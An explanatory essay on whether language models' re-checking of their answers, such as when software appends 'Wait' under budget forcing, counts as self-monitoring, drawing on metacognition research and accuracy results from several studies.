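# Prompted Re-checking in Language Models and Whether Self-monitoring Must Be Self-initiated

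## How one inserted word can make a model check its answer

Prompted re-checking means getting a language model to review an answer it has already produced. A user can do this by asking "are you sure?". A program can do it by preventing the model from finishing, adding a word such as "Wait" to its reasoning, and letting it continue. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a very simple version of this in *s1* and reported that the added word can lead a model to double-check its answer, often fixing a faulty step in the process.

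They meant the technique to make models spend more computation on hard problems. It also bears on whether a system keeps track of how its own thinking is going, a question psychologists and philosophers have long asked about people and animals. Someone adding up a column of figures may notice that the total looks too small and go back. In these experiments, a language model can also return to its work and replace a wrong answer with a right one, but something outside the model set the checking off. This is a difficulty for the self-monitoring reading, which holds that the model is monitoring its own reasoning as the person does.

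Here, a re-check is any stretch of reasoning in which a system examines an answer or step it has already produced. A re-check is triggered if someone or something outside the model started it by inserting a word, an instruction or a forced continuation. It is spontaneous if the model generated the words that began it, with no outside intervention at that point.

### One token at a time

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model assigns a probability to each possible next word: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your", 0.08 to "that", and almost zero to a word like "of". In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given all the tokens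 before it.

The model outputs only that list of probabilities, so separate software has to choose each token. It can draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable one. Suppose it draws "all". The software adds "all" to the end of the string and runs the model again, and now "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. (The chance of getting "all the" from the original string is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about one in three.) The process repeats, adding one token per pass, until the text ends.

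Jurafsky and Martin suggest thinking of the network as a black box that takes in tokens and outputs a probability distribution over the next token. The surrounding software runs the model, samples its tokens, and may insert or suppress some of them. Even stopping requires both the model and the software, because training teaches the model to give a high probability to a special token where a text should end, and the software halts when that token is sampled.

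On every pass, the model conditions on the entire string, including its own earlier output. A token that the software pasted in enters the calculation in the same way as one it sampled from the model. Adding text therefore steers the model without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:". The "A:" makes an answer the likely continuation, so "Charles" becomes probable, and once "Charles" is in the string, "Darwin" becomes probable too.

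### Reasoning traces

Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so a model that writes out intermediate steps can use them when it reaches its answer. In 2022 researchers found that prompting a model for such steps made it markedly more accurate on mathematical and symbolic problems. From 2024 onwards, developers began training models to write out these steps without being asked, according to Olev's university guest lecture *Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) lists mathematics, code and science as the main subjects of this training. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

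The result is a reasoning model, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers a question. The trace can be long, and the model ends it by generating a special token, the end-of-thinking marker, before starting the answer. A non-reasoning model replies without a separate trace, though its reply may include some working if the prompt asks for it. A single model can also work in both ways. Qwen 3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a switch that turns thinking on or off and a control that limits its length, according to *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that accompanies the RLHF Book.

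Traces often read like a person thinking aloud. They are where re-checks happen, and they are also where the surrounding software can step in.

### Budget forcing and the raspberry example

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest way to control how much computation a model uses on a question. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, and trained it further on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning traces that one of Google's Gemini models had written. The training took 26 minutes on 16 specialised processors and produced a reasoning model, which they named s1.

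They then controlled the length of the model's traces with a procedure they call budget forcing. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker as soon as the trace reaches a set limit, and the model moves on to its answer. To lengthen one, the software discards the marker when the model generates it and usually appends "Wait" in its place. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier.

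The paper's example is the question of how many r's are in "raspberry", which is awkward for a system that takes in tokens rather than letters. In its trace, s1 listed eight letters instead of nine and concluded that there were two r's. It then generated the end-of-thinking marker, but the software suppressed the marker and appended "Wait". The model continued from that word, went over the question again, and correctly counted three.

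Muennighoff and colleagues also published code that runs the same question, and the procedure in it is short.

1. The program sends the model the question, followed by the token that opens a reasoning trace. The model generates text until the end-of-thinking marker comes up or the trace reaches 32,000 tokens.
2. The program takes the text so far, without the marker, and joins "Wait" to the end of it.
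3. It sends the whole string back as a new prompt, and the model continues from "Wait".
4. When the model closes its trace again, the program stops interfering and the model writes its answer.

A setting determines how many times the program runs the second and third steps, and the raspberry script runs them once. The script always picks the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the change from two to three. According to a comment in the code, s1 gets the question wrong at first and budget forcing fixes it. This is one example chosen to illustrate a method, and it does not show how forcing affects accuracy over many problems.

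The string that goes back to the model contains no record that the model had closed its trace, because the marker is gone and "Wait" appears as ordinary text. The program also never examines the answer, so it would have appended "Wait" to a correct count of three as well.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists' standard terms for how people check their own thinking are monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, a chapter on how people keep track of what they remember, distinguish an object-level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, from a meta-level, which contains a model of that work. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level. In control, the meta-level changes what the object-level is doing by starting, continuing or ending an action. Control alone gives a system no information about how its work is going, so Nelson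 and Narens conclude that the system also needs a monitoring component that is logically independent of control. The distinction still holds without the two levels. Monitoring is then picking up information about how one's own processing is going, such as that an answer is probably wrong, and control is changing that processing, such as by continuing, revising or stopping.

A student learning vocabulary judges how well she knows a word and uses that judgement to decide whether to study it further or move on. The judgement can be badly off. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which Nelson and Leonesio told participants to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it. The participants recalled 49 per cent of the items on the test. So stopping too early does not by itself show that a system has no monitoring.

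Control can also operate without monitoring. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 language models for this by asking them, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. It then compared how often each model withdrew wrong answers with how often it withdrew right ones. If the rates are the same, the model is following a blanket policy, regardless of whether its answers are right. Five models kept nearly everything. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, withdrew between 91 and 99 per cent of its answers, even on four tasks where it had answered every question correctly. Eight others withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by at least 21 percentage points on average. Only this selective pattern suggests that monitoring and control were working together, and even there the test prompted the model to consider withdrawing its answer.

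By this standard, the software in the raspberry example follows a blanket policy. It exercised control by keeping the reasoning going, but it had no information about whether the reasoning was sound. s1 received no signal that it had miscounted, or where. If anything detected the mistake, it was the model's own continuation, which is why the self-monitoring reading is attractive.

However, s1 had already ended its trace with the wrong count, and without the intervention it would have answered two. Nelson and Narens list continuing an action as a form of control, but here a program written by other people exercised that control. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) traces the modern account of monitoring and control to a feedback loop that Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed in 1960. In their loop, a system compares its present state with its goal, acts on any discrepancy, compares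 again, and exits once the discrepancy is gone. s1 exited while the discrepancy remained, and the software sent it back into the loop.

Nelson and Narens also assume that a search through memory runs automatically once it has begun. They consider the search self-directed because the person sets up the cue that starts it, for instance by deciding to go through the alphabet to try to recall a name. In the raspberry trace, the software set up the cue, which was the word "Wait".

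It is also unclear whether the recount involved detecting an error, since a model that merely counts again from the beginning can arrive at three without any sign that two was wrong. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often use "metacognition" to mean simply reflecting on outputs and revising them, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. The corrected trace might show only this kind of reflection and revision. Even if the recount did draw on information that the first count was wrong, the model already had that information when it tried to end its trace, and used it only because a program would not let it stop. Whether this rules out self-monitoring depends on whether a system must start its own checks for them to count, a requirement that has weaker and stronger versions.

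## The self-initiation condition and the argument built on it

Starting is only one part of a check. The others are detecting a problem, correcting it, and stopping. A writer does all four herself when she rereads her draft, spots a wrong date, replaces it, and puts the draft away. An editor can take over any of these parts by sending the draft back, circling the date, writing in the right one, or telling her to stop checking.

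A language model's check comes apart along the same lines.

| Part of the check | Inside the model | Outside the model | In the raspberry example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The model generates "Wait" | A user asks "are you sure?", or a program appends "Wait" | Outside |
| Detection of a problem | The model's continuation picks up that a step is wrong | A separate program tests the answer and reports an error | Inside, if anything detected the miscount |
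| Correction | The model writes a new step | A user supplies the right answer | Inside |
| Stopping | The model generates the end-of-thinking marker | A program inserts the marker at a set limit | The program overrode the model's first stop and accepted its second |

Mixtures like this are common. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) observe that what researchers call self-correction in models is fragile and often depends on prompts, verifiers or other outside support.

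Even if one part of self-monitoring comes from outside, the other parts may come from the system itself, and experiments can separate them. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained small artificial agents, which began with no language, to coordinate by exchanging tokens. The environment echoed each agent's token back to it, and the agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the intended message. To address the objection that the agents had merely learned to use an input the designers gave them, Wu and Xiao listed what the environment did not supply: a record of the intended message, the attribution of the echo to the agent's own message, and a policy for responding to a mismatch. In one control, they replaced the echo with a token that the same agent had sent in a different episode, which preserved the input's statistics but removed its information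 about the current episode. Experiments with an inserted "Wait" should similarly separate what the model adds from what the word supplies.

### Four versions of the condition

The self-initiation condition singles out the start. In its plainest wording, a check counts as self-monitoring only if the system itself starts it. People could mean several things by this:

- The *every-time version* requires the system to start each check that counts.
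- The *capacity version* requires the system to be able to start some checks, and then lets prompted ones count as well.
- The *regulation version* requires the system to steer the check once it is under way, whoever started it.
- The *responsive version* requires the start to respond to the system's own sign of trouble, such as an impression that a total looks too small.

Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to check a sum, and the pupil finds a mistake and fixes it. The every-time version does not count this as self-monitoring. The capacity version does, provided that the pupil sometimes checks her work unasked. The regulation version also does, because she decided where to look and what to change. The responsive version does not, because she checked in response to the teacher's instruction rather than a sign of trouble.

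Another pupil might look over every sum twice out of habit. She starts all her own checks, whether or not anything looks wrong, so she satisfies the every-time version but fails the responsive one. Conversely, a program could read a model's probabilities and insert "Wait" only when none was clearly highest. The sign of trouble would then come from the model, but the program would start the check.

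### Being the source of an activity

Part of the case for such a condition comes from work on agency, which asks what distinguishes something a creature does from something that happens to it. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three requirements. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. They call the second requirement interactional asymmetry. A kitten being warmed by its mother doesn't meet it because the mother drives the interaction, even though the warmth serves the kitten's own need to keep its temperature within bounds.

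It is hard to say what being an active source amounts to. It cannot mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Measurable influence on events will not do either, because gravity dominates a dive into the sea almost as completely as it dominates an accidental fall from a cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, which they call modulation and write as three equations:

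dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each state's rate of change depends on both states. The equation for p, one of the conditions in Q, breaks the symmetry because the agent's own state changes p for a limited time T. For example, a diver's muscles push her off the ledge into free fall, after which the physics is much the same for her as for someone who slipped.

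An agent only has to be capable of some modulations at certain times, and in extreme cases being able to halt an interaction is enough. That supports the capacity version of the self-initiation condition but not the every-time version. The example of the gliding bird favours the regulation version, since the bird steers while the wind pushes it.

Their example of Parkinson's disease points towards the responsive version. A patient's own body produces her tremors, so they meet the asymmetry requirement, but they follow no norm of hers, and Barandiaran and colleagues deny that they are actions. A model that wrote "Wait" at random intervals would start its own re-checks much as a body starts a tremor. The recount by s1 resembles the warming of the kitten if the software alone produced it, but it is closer to gliding if information about the miscount affected what s1 wrote next.

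This support is limited. Barandiaran and colleagues model their definition on living cells, which produce and repair themselves, and they hold that an artefact owes its identity to the people who use or describe it. A language model would probably fail their requirement of individuality, which would rule out agency in its spontaneous re-checks as well as in those triggered by "Wait". Agency also concerns what a system does, whereas monitoring is picking up information. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that monitors a system without controlling it or starting anything.

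### Metacognition as self-regulation

Accounts of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, support the condition more directly. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, counts the operations that initiate, modify and regulate more basic processes as part of control. In Miller, Galanter and Pribram's feedback loop, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, a mismatch itself triggers the correction. Memory seems to work similarly. According to Nelson and Narens, people decide whether to search for an answer based on a very rapid feeling that they know it, which they can report sooner than they can recall the answer.

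The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that even 20-month-old toddlers selectively turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is. The child detects the problem and seeks help, and the adult supplies the correction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, which must determine when to verify information and when a task is finished.

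All of this favours the responsive version as a description of how self-regulation normally works, but it does not show that every check must begin that way. For each finding, *Agentic Large Language Models* asks what the model monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result controls what the model does next. It does not ask who started the monitoring. Ji and colleagues count monitoring as metacognitive only when the system can use what it tracks for later evaluation or control, but they also treat a correction triggered by a disagreeing verifier as a form of self-evaluation.

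The every-time version would also discard much of the evidence that people monitor themselves, because psychologists usually get that evidence by prompting them. In one experiment described in the encyclopedia, three-year-olds could skip questions in a memory test. In a later test they had to answer every question, and they did better on the ones they had accepted than on the ones they had skipped. Although the experimenters had set up the choice, psychologists take this pattern as a sign that the children could tell what they remembered.

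### The lightweight account and its critics

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection without any condition on how it starts. They wanted a definition broad enough to cover animals, machines and imaginary aliens. On their definition, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that makes the information available for controlling its current behaviour. It need not use the information or represent the states as mental. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, calls this the lightweight account, a name she takes from Comsa and Shanahan's work on language models.

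Kammerer and Frankish treat control over when introspection happens as only one way in which introspective systems can differ. They imagine people who cannot detect their emotions directly. An unconscious mechanism monitors these people's behaviour for signs of anger and makes them literally see red. This mechanism is a form of introspection even though nobody decides to check. By this standard, inserting "Wait" does not stop s1's re-check from counting as introspection. Whether it counts depends on whether s1 represented its own miscount, or its uncertainty about the count, in a form that could change the tokens that followed.

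Zakharova objects that the account would count ordinary self-regulation, such as sweating and the workings of the immune system, as introspection. She describes a heating system whose thermostats exchange readings, adjust the temperature of each room and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors, regulates and reports on its own states, but it does not introspect. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova answers that the mechanism could be identical whether or not the states are mental, since their account does not require a system to represent its states as mental. If a person's mental states happened to correlate closely with the thermostat readings, she could "introspect" by reading the display.

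This is a serious problem for the lightweight account as a definition of introspection, but it does not support the self-initiation condition. Sweating begins inside the body and a thermostat switches the heating on by itself, both in response to a deviation, so Zakharova's examples meet even the responsive version of the condition. Self-initiation therefore does not distinguish self-monitoring from what a thermostat does.

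Other attempts to define metacognition or introspection also don't consider what initiates the process. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a similar worry that keeping one's balance might count as metacognitive. Defenders reply that metacognition assesses the quality of cognitive work, such as remembering or solving a problem, and that it involves conscious feelings. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, thinks Kammerer and Frankish's definition is about as useful as a definition of "bistrospection", the representation of local restaurants. He would restrict introspection to conscious states, and to processes distinct from those we use to learn about other people's conscious states. A re-check that works only by rereading the trace would fail his test whether the model or a program started it, because anyone can read a trace.

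### Control without monitoring

A start can also come from a process that has no information about how things are going. Nelson and Narens include a mechanism of this kind, with control and no feedback, among the arrangements they contrast with their own. The notation of Ji and colleagues makes the difference exact. Let u be some intermediate product, such as a reasoning trace. Monitoring and evaluation turn u into z, an assessment of how the work is going, and a policy π then selects an action a:

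u → z → a, with a = π(z)

Under a blanket policy, π returns the same action for every z, so the system does not need to compute z. In the raspberry script, that action is to append "Wait".

Cacioli's comparison of withdrawal rates also works for the start of a re-check:

P(start | answer wrong) − P(start | answer right)

For budget forcing, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. A model's spontaneous re-checks would also score near zero if they followed a blanket policy. A clearly positive result would favour the responsive version but not prove it, because hard questions may produce both more errors and more re-checks. *Automatic Minds* (2025), which compares language models with hypnotised people, raises the same problem about confidence. A model's stated confidence may reflect how difficult the prompt looks rather than any insight into the gaps in its own knowledge.

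A check that is started on every answer can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A screening programme can invite everyone over fifty, healthy or ill, and the scan may still tell them apart. Likewise, software can append "Wait" to every trace while the model mostly changes the answers that were wrong. In budget forcing, the software applies the prompt whether or not the answer is right, and the zero above describes only the software.

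Another of Cacioli's tasks gives little evidence about whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would act on its doubts when it had good reason to. Before each question, a model could choose to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet chose to answer directly 98.6 per cent of the time, although it had shown the most selective withdrawals of all the models, withdrawing wrong answers more often than right ones by an average of 39 percentage points. Cacioli reads this as monitoring without regulation, in which a model can assess an answer afterwards but does not act on such assessments beforehand. However, a model with a better than even chance of being right earns more by answering than by taking a hint, and Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1 on the task, so answering nearly everything was sensible.

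### The argument in two forms

The argument against the self-monitoring reading combines the self-initiation condition with the facts about budget forcing. Its direct form concerns only triggered re-checks:

1. A check counts as self-monitoring only if the system itself starts it.
2. In a triggered re-check, something outside the model starts the check.
3. Therefore triggered re-checks are not self-monitoring.

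The debunking form goes on to the re-checks that models start themselves:

4. Spontaneous re-checks resemble triggered ones. The same words introduce them, and they correct the same kinds of mistake.
5. If they resemble each other in this way, the same process produces both, and it involves no self-monitoring in either case.
6. Therefore spontaneous re-checks are not self-monitoring either.

*Automatic Minds* comes close to this argument but does not make it. It describes "pseudo-monitoring", in which a model generates text that resembles evaluation without evaluating anything, and it suggests that prompted reflections may be an advanced form of contextual reasoning. This doubt is about what happens during a re-check, so it would apply regardless of who started the re-check.

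The direct form of the argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on its premises, and premise 1 changes with the version of the condition. On the every-time version, the conclusion follows immediately, but so does the claim that the pupil who found her slip was not monitoring her own work. The responsive version also rules out budget forcing as self-monitoring, and more plausibly, because the program appends "Wait" regardless of the answer. On the regulation version, premise 1 is no longer about how the check starts, and a defender of the argument would have to show that the model does not steer the check.

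Under the capacity version, if a model can start some of its own re-checks, its triggered ones may also count as self-monitoring. To exclude them, one would first have to show that the model's spontaneous re-checks are not genuine. The debunking form is meant to show this, but it uses the direct form's conclusion as a premise. Anyone who holds the capacity version and uses both forms is therefore arguing in a circle.

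The debunking form depends on premise 5, which nothing in the direct form supports. Triggered re-checks failed the condition because they began outside the model, and that reason does not apply to spontaneous ones. In a fire drill, someone presses a button, the bell rings, and everyone walks downstairs as they would in a fire. The drill shows that the bell and the walking can happen without smoke, but not that the alarm cannot detect smoke. To show that, one would have to hold smoke under the detector, or find from the records that the bell rings as often without a fire as with one.

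The debunking form therefore needs the extra premise that the model spontaneously generates "Wait" whether or not anything has gone wrong, perhaps because the traces it learned from contain the word at regular intervals. Spontaneous re-checks would then also follow a blanket policy, and they would fail the responsive version even though they began inside the model. The success of an inserted "Wait" cannot establish that premise.

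It does establish the weaker claim that "Wait, let me count again" followed by a correction is less evidence than it may seem that the model had detected a mistake, because a similar passage follows when a program inserts "Wait" regardless of whether there is a mistake. The self-monitoring reading therefore has less support, though it may still be true.

### Evidence for and against the premises

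The philosophy of action bears on Premise 1. Harry Frankfurt focused on whether a behaviour's course adjusts to interference, and Fred Dretske distinguished what triggers a behaviour from what gave the trigger its effect. Studies of people who check their work only when told to are also relevant. If these people detect their errors well once prompted, it is hard to deny that they monitor themselves, and the every-time version of the premise looks too strict.

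Premise 2, that the re-checking is started from outside, depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, since a finished product may contain both the model and the program that inserts "Wait". It also depends on whether that particular word causes the re-checking. If a model re-checks just as readily after a different word, or after no word at all, then the insertion does more to let the model continue than to make it check, and the model does more to start the re-checking than premise 2 allows.

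Researchers can test the resemblance claimed in premise 4 by comparing triggered and spontaneous re-checks. To test the extra premise in the debunking form, they need to examine the model's internal state just before it generates "Wait" unprompted. They can check whether that state differs depending on whether the preceding step is right or wrong, and whether changing the state makes the model more or less likely to generate the word.

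Both forms of the argument leave open whether a triggered re-check detects errors. If models that re-checked their answers changed right ones to wrong as readily as they corrected wrong ones, there would be little sign of any monitoring. If they mainly changed wrong answers, something in the model would be distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, even though the program that started the check could not.

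## What forced re-checking does to accuracy

Budget forcing can raise a model's accuracy, usually by a few percentage points and only over the first few insertions. That alone does not show that the model detects its mistakes, because forcing also makes the model write more, which might improve its answers even if it checks nothing.

### The results in *s1*

In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues report results on three sets of questions. AIME24 has 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. With budget forcing, s1's score rose from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent on AIME24, from 92.6 to 93.0 on MATH500 and from 56.6 to 59.6 on GPQA Diamond.

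The largest gain is on AIME24, where s1 solved 17 of 30 problems with forcing and 15 without. Muennighoff and colleagues also compare s1 with a version trained on 59,000 examples, which scored 53.3 on AIME24 against s1's 50.0. The 95 per cent confidence interval they report for that difference is −13 to +20 points. The interval for forcing may be narrower, since the forced and unforced runs begin with the same trace, but a gain of two problems is still weak evidence.

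The software suppressed the end-of-thinking marker two, four or six times per problem, and the score had stopped rising by six. Suppressing the marker too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop instead of reasoning further.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether the choice of word mattered by suppressing the marker twice and appending different words, or none. The scores are percentages.

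| What the software did | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Continued twice, no word | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Continued twice, "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Continued twice, "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Continued twice, "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The scores in the top row are slightly higher than the 92.6 and 56.6 that s1 achieved with no intervention. The difference apparently comes from a limit of about 30,000 tokens, after which the software made the model give its best guess. If so, the whole gain on MATH500 and a third of the gain on GPQA Diamond came from cutting off very long traces, not from "Wait".

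Making s1 continue without adding a word tests whether more room to reason is enough to raise accuracy. Under this condition, s1 solved no more AIME24 problems than when it was allowed to stop, and it answered 14 fewer MATH500 questions and five fewer GPQA questions correctly. Adding "Wait" avoided both losses. What the model writes after the interruption therefore depends on the added word.

The control does not show that "Wait" made the model check its work. "Hmm" did equally well on two of the tests, and "Alternatively", which suggests trying another method, matched both on GPQA. Most of the advantage of "Wait" over the wordless continuation also arises because the wordless continuation did worse than letting s1 stop. Compared with stopping, "Wait" gained one problem on AIME24, none on MATH500 and four on GPQA. The comparison lists accuracy but not token counts, so the wordless continuations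 may have been shorter or more repetitive, which would make them a poor match for the extra computation after "Wait".

### Repaired and spoiled answers

A change in accuracy combines two opposite effects, because a re-check can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let a be the model's accuracy before the re-check, h the share of its right answers that the re-check spoils, and c the share of its wrong answers that the re-check repairs. Accuracy afterwards is

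a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stay right, and the second is the share that were wrong and become right. Accuracy rises only if (1 − a)c, the share of answers repaired, is greater than ah, the share spoiled, or c/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is right half the time gains whenever c is greater than h. A model that is right 93 per cent of the time, as s1 is on MATH500, gains only if the re-check repairs wrong answers at more than 13 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

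Adding "Wait" left s1 with 465 correct answers on MATH500, the same number as before. It may have changed no answers, or it may have corrected some and made an equal number of right answers wrong. Continuing without an added word reduced the number to 451, so at least 14 of the right answers (3 per cent) became wrong, and more did if any wrong answers were corrected.

Even a large gain is compatible with a blanket policy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. Software then makes it throw away every answer and solve each question again, with longer working and no reference to the first attempt. The second attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the first one did. Here h is 0.4 and c is 0.6, so the new accuracy is

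0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60

The policy turns 16 right answers wrong and 36 wrong answers right, raising accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent. The procedure does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so an answer has the same chance of ending up right whether it started right or wrong. In the formula, this means that 1 − h equals c.

The same example shows that a model can change mainly its wrong answers without assessing its first attempts. Suppose the second attempt reproduces a wrong answer one time in ten. The model then changes 54 of its 60 wrong answers but only 16 of its 40 right ones. This happens because a second wrong answer can differ from the first, while two right answers must agree.

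Real questions also differ in difficulty, and a model tends to get easy ones right twice and hard ones wrong twice. So 1 − h will usually be greater than c even if the second attempt doesn't use the first. To show that a re-check detects errors, researchers have to compare it with a fresh attempt of similar length.

### A trained replacement for "Wait"

Both rates can be estimated from an experiment by Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*. They added one new token to each of three small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. They then trained only the list of numbers that represents that token, rewarding continuations that led to a correct answer in the required format. The software inserted the trained token where it would otherwise have inserted "Wait".

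Ringel and colleagues compared the learned token with "Wait" and with an explicit instruction, "Critique your previous step and try again". The table gives their scores, as percentages, for up to three insertions on AIME24 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Model and test | No forcing | "Wait" | Instruction to critique | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 83.7 |
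| Qwen 1.5B, AIME24 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME24 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B, AIME24 | 35.7 | 38.4 | 35.7 | 41.3 |

These numbers are more reliable than those in *s1* because each model answered every AIME problem 64 times. "Wait" added between 0.1 and 2.7 points on AIME24, compared with 6.7 in *s1*, though the models were different and "Wait" was inserted fewer times than in *s1*. A limit of 9,216 tokens may also have left little room for forcing on AIME, where traces were already long. The gains on GSM8K were larger and clearly outside the margin of error.

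The instruction to critique did no better than leaving the models alone. This is evidence against the idea that forcing works by telling a model to look for errors, since the most explicit request for a check helped least. The learned token usually produced longer traces, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. However, Ringel and colleagues also found the advantage among traces of similar length.

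Some apparent gains and losses came from how answers were scored rather than from reasoning. Ringel and colleagues first used a program that recognised only answers in a required format. With this scoring, "Wait" reduced the 1.5B model's GSM8K score from 66.0 to 62.9 per cent. When another language model judged the answers the program could not read, "Wait" raised the score from 78.1 to 80.1 per cent. Forcing had made the model less likely to use the required format, and the program marked answers in other formats wrong.

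For the learned token and the 1.5B model, they also report how often an answer was right under one condition and wrong under the other. On GSM8K, 7 per cent of all questions went from wrong to right and 2 per cent from right to wrong. These shares are (1 − a)c and ah in the formula. The model began with 78 per cent right, so c is about 0.07/0.22, or 32 per cent, and h is about 0.02/0.78, or 3 per cent. On AIME24, 9 per cent of answers moved each way, so there was no net gain. The same calculation puts c at about 12 per cent and h at about 38 per cent.

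On GSM8K, about 97 per cent of initially right answers ended up right, compared with about 32 per cent of initially wrong ones. Under the hypothetical blanket policy, the two rates were equal. Error detection could explain the gap, but so could differences in question difficulty. The models also sampled their tokens at random, so unless the two runs shared their first trace, some answers would have changed without any re-check. This may account for much of the change on AIME24.

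One of their published traces shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. The problem was to calculate how much a farmer earns in a week from selling 252 eggs a day at $2 a dozen, and the model first answered $7,938. After the inserted token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and got the correct answer, $294. As with the raspberry recount, it may just have solved the problem a second time.

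### Repeated forcing

With enough insertions, the gains turn into losses. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, applied budget forcing repeatedly to the same three DeepSeek models, within a limit of 32,000 tokens. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. It then fell to 70.3 per cent as the average trace grew to 15,980 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME24.

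The formula shows that forced re-checking must have corrected at least 29 per cent of the wrong answers to produce the early rise in accuracy. The later fall means that further re-checking made at least a fifth of the right answers wrong. A model that reliably detected that its answer was right could have kept it however many times the software made it re-check. Any information these models had about their answers did not prevent the loss of accuracy under prolonged forcing.

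Ghosal and colleagues think that even the early gain is an illusion. They propose that forcing spreads the model's answers more widely, so that some land on the right one by chance. In their mathematical illustration, the model's answers form a bell curve with centre μ_π and variance σ_π², and the reward forms another with centre μ_r and variance σ_r². The expected reward is

E[r] = 1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²)) × exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²)))

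If the model's answers are centred away from the peak of the reward, widening their spread at first brings more of them near the peak. Once σ_r² + σ_π² exceeds (μ_r − μ_π)², further widening mostly moves answers away from the peak, and the reward declines. If the answers are already centred on the peak, any extra spread lowers the reward.

The entropy of the 1.5B model's final answers indicates how widely its probabilities are spread. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH500, accuracy rose by 1.5 points as entropy increased slightly, from 0.02 to 0.12, but fell to 78.3 per cent as entropy rose further to 3.0. That was below the 83.2 per cent the model scored without forced re-checking.

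The measurements support the explanation of the decline better than the explanation of the early gain. The 1.5B model initially answered 82.2 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly, so forced re-checking could raise accuracy only if it corrected wrong answers at more than 4.6 times the rate at which it made right answers wrong. Random changes would tend to lower accuracy, since nearly all the possible answers to an arithmetic problem are wrong. Longer working or error detection could more easily produce the early gain, but these results do not distinguish between the two.

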